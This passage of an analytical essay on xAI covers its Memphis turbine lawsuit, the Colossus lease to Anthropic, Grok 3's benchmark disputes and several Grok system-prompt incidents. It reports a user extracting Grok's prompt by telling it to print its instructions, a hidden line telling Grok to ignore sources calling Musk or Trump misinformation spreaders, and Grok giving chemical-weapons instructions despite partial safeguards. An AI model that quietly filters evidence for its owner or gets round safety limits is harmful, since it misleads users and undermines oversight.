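Judge Debra M. Brown rejected both arguments on 30 October 2026 and let the case proceed. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but held that this position did not bind the court and that the turbines did not count as mobile. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. SpaceX had not commented publicly on the decision when Stan reported it.

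The federal government has taken xAI's side. On 19 October, the court refused a Justice Department attempt to end the case. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit. In November, Loynds (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem* that xAI had more gas generators near Memphis than it had disclosed, most of them in Mississippi.

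### Colossus 2 and the lease to Anthropic

xAI bought the land for Colossus 2 in March 2025, for almost $80 million. At the Grok 3 launch it had already announced a cluster of 1.2 gigawatts, about five times the power of the first, according to Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. By July 2026 the two sites together provided about 1 gigawatt, Fortune (2026) reported.

In May 2026, xAI's competitor Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of the original site, now called Colossus 1. That came to more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

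SpaceX had wanted to use Colossus 1 together with two newer sites to train its most advanced models, but had trouble connecting them, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). The other sites were more than 10 miles away, and the network equipment was ageing. A signal takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fibre, about 50 times as long as it takes to cross a 300-metre building. Colossus 1 also had a mixture of chips, which TechInformed lists as H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s. In a synchronised run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones unless engineers give them different amounts of work.

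Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that demand for Grok was weak and the chatbot used only 11% of the site's computing power. Both explanations may be true, since a cluster that is hard to train on and not needed to run a chatbot is an obvious one to rent out. Neither means that the original build failed, because Colossus 1 had trained Grok 3 in one building, and the difficulties Ludlow describes arose mainly from connecting it to other buildings.

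The lease also drew criticism because of the turbines. Willison quoted Andy Masley, a writer who usually rebuts exaggerated claims about data centres, as saying he would not run his computing at this one.

The deal has since grown. SpaceX's June prospectus listed a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a discount in the first two months. Anthropic's filing puts the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated from the filings that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company can leave with 90 days' notice, which it can first give in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. Musk has said SpaceX might need the computing power back.

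## Grok 3 and Babuschkin's account of how xAI worked, 2025 to 2026

xAI built Colossus to train Grok 3, and launched the model in a livestream on Monday, 17 February 2025. Musk called it "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). Babuschkin was one of three co-founders who presented it with him, and Buntz gave his title as chief engineer. His place in the presentation shows how senior he was, though not which parts of the model he had worked on.

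### Ten times the computing power

xAI's engineers said in the livestream that Grok 3 had more than ten times the computing power of Grok-2, CBS News reported. Two days later, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) compared it instead with "previous state-of-the-art models", which could mean other companies' models too. Buntz applied the ratio to xAI's old and new clusters, and added that Musk thought the true figure was closer to 15.

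The tenfold claim is roughly consistent with the sizes of the clusters. Colossus started with 100,000 GPUs, 12.5 times the 8,000 that xAI reportedly used for Grok-2 and about 15 times the 6,500 that were reportedly doing useful work. But the computation in a training run also depends on how long it lasts. Buntz gives about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, which 100,000 GPUs could supply in 83 days, well within the time between September 2024 and the launch. The claim is plausible but cannot be confirmed, because xAI did not publish a count of operations for either model.

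The table shows xAI's own results for Grok 3 without its reasoning mode. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench of programming problems, MMLU-Pro of harder questions in the style of MMLU, and SimpleQA of short factual questions.

| Test | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 75.4% | 64.7% | 59.1% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
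| LiveCodeBench | 57.0% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.9% | 79.1% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA | 43.6% | 44.3% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |

Grok 3 had a large lead in science and programming, a tiny one on MMLU-Pro, and came just behind Google's Gemini on SimpleQA. It also took first place in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its score of 1402 made it the first model to reach 1,400. On this scale, a model that leads another by $d$ points should win a share of votes equal to

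$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 20-point lead therefore means winning about 53% of the time. The votes measure which answers people like, and people may like a wrong answer.

### One attempt against 64

The launch also introduced a reasoning mode called Think, in which the model works through a problem for seconds or minutes before answering. xAI tested it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. Its chart put both Grok models ahead of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting. But the Grok scores in the lead came from a method called cons@64, short for "consensus at 64". The model answers each question 64 times, and only its most common answer counts. The score for o3-mini-high came from single attempts. Data Phoenix set out the figures:

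| Model | Single attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not shown |

A small example shows why voting raises a score. Suppose an exam has ten questions. On eight of them, a model gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other two it is right only 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. With one attempt at each question, it will score on average

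$$8 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.1 = 5.8$$

or 58%. With 64 attempts, the right answer will almost always win the vote on the first eight questions. Even if all the wrong answers to a question agreed with each other, the chance of their matching or beating the right one would be below one in a thousand. The other two questions will almost certainly stay wrong, so the score rises to 80%. The model knows nothing more than before. Voting removes its occasional mistakes, but not the ones it makes consistently, and uses 64 times as much computation.

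Voting even changed the ranking of xAI's own models. Grok 3 mini scored higher on single attempts, but Grok 3 moved ahead because it gained 16 points from voting and mini gained only about 9.

On 20 February, Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Babuschkin replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used," in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025).

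Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published single-attempt and 64-attempt scores side by side, but that precedent supports only xAI's scoring method, not its comparison. Data Phoenix pointed out that OpenAI had given its older model, o1, 64 attempts to show that o3-mini-high could beat it with one. xAI gave the extra attempts to its own model, which won only because of them.

xAI did not hide the lower scores, since it published them in the same announcement. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, called the charts "more or less cheating", though he did not consider them a lie.

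Power's claim about every evaluation is harder to judge. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3's reasoning model scored 85% on GPQA and o3-mini 80%, but the Grok score again relied on a large, unspecified amount of computation. Even comparing single attempts is not quite fair, because the "high" setting makes o3-mini work longer on each one. Some people in the argument said a fair test would give every model the same computing budget, which neither company had done.

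### The instruction about Musk and Trump

Within days, Babuschkin was responding to another problem. Users had found that Grok 3 would name Donald Trump or Musk when they asked who deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure", Nolan reported. As a quick fix, xAI added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before the user's message. The line stopped Grok from commenting on such cases while the team looked for the cause.

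On 23 February, users discovered another new line that told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok often searched the web and X before answering, so this line could change its answers by removing evidence, without any change to its weights. According to eWeek, the line came out when a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. VentureBeat traced the screenshots to a user known as Wyatt Walls. The screenshots alone were weak evidence because chatbots sometimes invent instructions, but Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real.

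Babuschkin explained in several posts that an employee had seen negative posts on X, thought the change would help, and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He described the person as "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that code reviewers had missed the change, that xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

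If reviewers approved the update without noticing a line that protected the company's owner, more than one person failed, and the employee's previous job explains very little. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. He had reportedly resigned after a dispute with management over a post that ranked Grok 3 below OpenAI's best models at coding. Javi Soto, an OpenAI engineer, accused xAI's management of "throwing an employee under the bus".

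Mowshowitz suspected that the employee had in fact absorbed xAI's culture and had done what they thought Musk would want. That is a guess about motive. He also argued, without relying on that guess, that a company whose culture lets new staff push such a change alone cannot blame them for not knowing the culture. The only evidence that Musk was not involved is Babuschkin's word.

### Did open prompts show the system working?

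Babuschkin also argued that the episode reflected well on xAI. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should", he wrote, adding that he was glad the company kept its prompts open. Users had found the line, and xAI had removed it. Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly.

But in February xAI had not yet published the prompts, which were open only in the sense that it did little to stop users from extracting them. The prompt even told Grok not to reveal its instructions, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out. Babuschkin said this line was there to stop Grok from bringing up its instructions when nobody had asked. That is a reasonable aim, but xAI could have told Grok to discuss them only on request.

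Letting users see the prompt exposes a bad change only after it has reached them, and only if one of them looks. Review is supposed to stop such a change earlier, but here it failed. Prompts also don't show everything that shapes an answer. By 13 April, The Decoder had found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation, even when the question was rephrased. The Decoder suspected a deliberate change. A company can make such a change through further training, which doesn't show up in the prompt.

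The next incident tested Babuschkin's claim more directly. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It did not name the person or publish the text of the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* linked the incident to February's because both came from edits to the system prompt.

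xAI then announced three changes, according to VentureBeat:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems had missed.

With the second measure, xAI in effect admitted that the controls in place since February had been too weak. The first, publishing its prompts, went further than most competitors did. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November comparison by the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, found that xAI regularly published its prompts and that Anthropic did so for its own apps. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

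The prompts xAI published were still incomplete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one that described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts, and thought xAI should publish them automatically instead of by hand. Other contentious lines had been public. PolitiFact noted that xAI had updated the published prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line was public before the worst posts appeared, but publishing it did not prevent them.

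Willison also reported that one of Babuschkin's posts on openness had since disappeared from X. Babuschkin had written in the post that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what the company asked Grok to do. The reason for the deletion is unknown.

### The culture in the farewell post

Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. In his farewell post, which is his fullest account of how xAI worked, he credited Musk with teaching him to dig into technical problems personally and to have a "maniacal sense of urgency". He thanked his team for late nights and sacrifices, and wrote that xAI had shipped frontier models "faster than any company in history".

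Babuschkin's farewell post is better evidence of what he valued than of what xAI was like for everyone else, because people rarely criticise their colleagues in a public farewell and he had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Musk. The story of the BIOS fault in Memphis does support his account of senior people working on technical details at night. The same habits also carry risks. Babuschkin presented the February change as a failure to absorb xAI's culture, but it resembles the culture he praised. An employee who sees a problem on X and fixes it without asking anyone is working urgently and taking personal responsibility, but without the judgement that culture requires.

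### Faster than any company in history?

xAI's releases came at a steady pace:

| Model | Release | Months since xAI's launch in July 2023 | Months since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 4 | – |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 13 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 19 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 | 5 |

Whether this was a record depends on what Babuschkin meant. The gaps between xAI's models were short but not unique, since Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than four months after Claude 3.

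The time xAI took to reach the frontier better supports his claim. OpenAI was more than seven years old when it released GPT-4, and Anthropic was about three when it released Claude 3. xAI reached a similar position with Grok 3 in 19 months, or about 22 counting from April 2023, when Musk gave Babuschkin's team its goals. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent about two hours with Grok 3 and placed its reasoning near that of OpenAI's strongest models. He called the timescale "unprecedented", though he understated it by at least seven months when he wrote that the team had started from scratch about a year earlier.

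DeepSeek complicates Babuschkin's claim. The Chinese company was founded in July 2023 and released its reasoning model R1 18 months later, in January 2025. Karpathy thought Grok 3 was only slightly better than R1. DeepSeek had a head start because it grew out of a hedge fund that already had AI researchers and GPUs, but xAI also began with experienced people from leading laboratories. Babuschkin's claim is defensible if Grok 3 counts as a frontier model and R1 does not; otherwise, xAI was one of the two fastest.

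Release dates also flatter xAI a little, because xAI launched Grok 3 and its smaller version while both were still in training.

Grok 3 reportedly used 200 million GPU-hours, about six times the 31 million that Buntz lists for Meta's Llama 3.1 and about 70 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3, so xAI's speed is not evidence that it worked efficiently. Mowshowitz concluded that xAI had relied on "brute force" and that a model this expensive should have been further ahead. He doubted that the company was as good at training models as its main rivals. On this view, xAI's advantage was getting a huge cluster working quickly, which is also what Babuschkin describes in the most detail.

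### Safety and the cost of speed

Critics also argued that xAI saved time by neglecting safety. It released Grok 3 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. Soon after the launch, the technology entrepreneur Linus Ekenstam said that Grok 3 had given him detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. VentureBeat reported that xAI added safeguards, which Ekenstam found helpful, although he could still get around some of them. The company had published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 but missed its own deadline for the final version, according to Platformer.

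Grok 4 followed in July, again without a published account of its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with industry practice. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quoted a similar complaint from Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who noted that other companies, including DeepSeek, published such documents. Both men worked for competitors, but anyone could easily check that the documents were missing.

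The problem continued after Babuschkin left. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F, with 0.65 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI ranked seventh of nine companies, down from fourth in the previous edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. xAI's fall is weak evidence about Babuschkin's work, since he had been gone for almost a year. The earlier gaps are more relevant to him, because he led much of the engineering when xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4. No source shows what he said about safety inside the company, or whether he could have delayed a release.

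### Rebuilding xAI

On 12 March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Guodong Zhang, who had overseen image generation, announced his departure the same day. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that nine of the 11 founders other than Musk had left by 16 March. About a dozen senior engineers had also left. xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an agent that could do any office job, after co-founder Toby Pohlen left within weeks of being appointed to lead it.

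Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganisation and told staff that some people suited the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He also apologised to talented applicants whom xAI had turned away and said he was going back through the rejected applications, which suggests that the plan was not going smoothly.

Musk's statement is hard to reconcile with Babuschkin's farewell and with Musk's own warm reply to it seven months earlier. Musk did not say whether the faulty foundations were the organisation, the products or the software, and only faulty software would point clearly to Babuschkin's early work. Musk announced a replacement training stack in May, which suggests that he meant the software at least in part. But a system that suits a company of 100 people in a hurry may not suit the much larger company it becomes, and xAI had used the original stack to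 get from its first prototype to Grok 3 in under two years.
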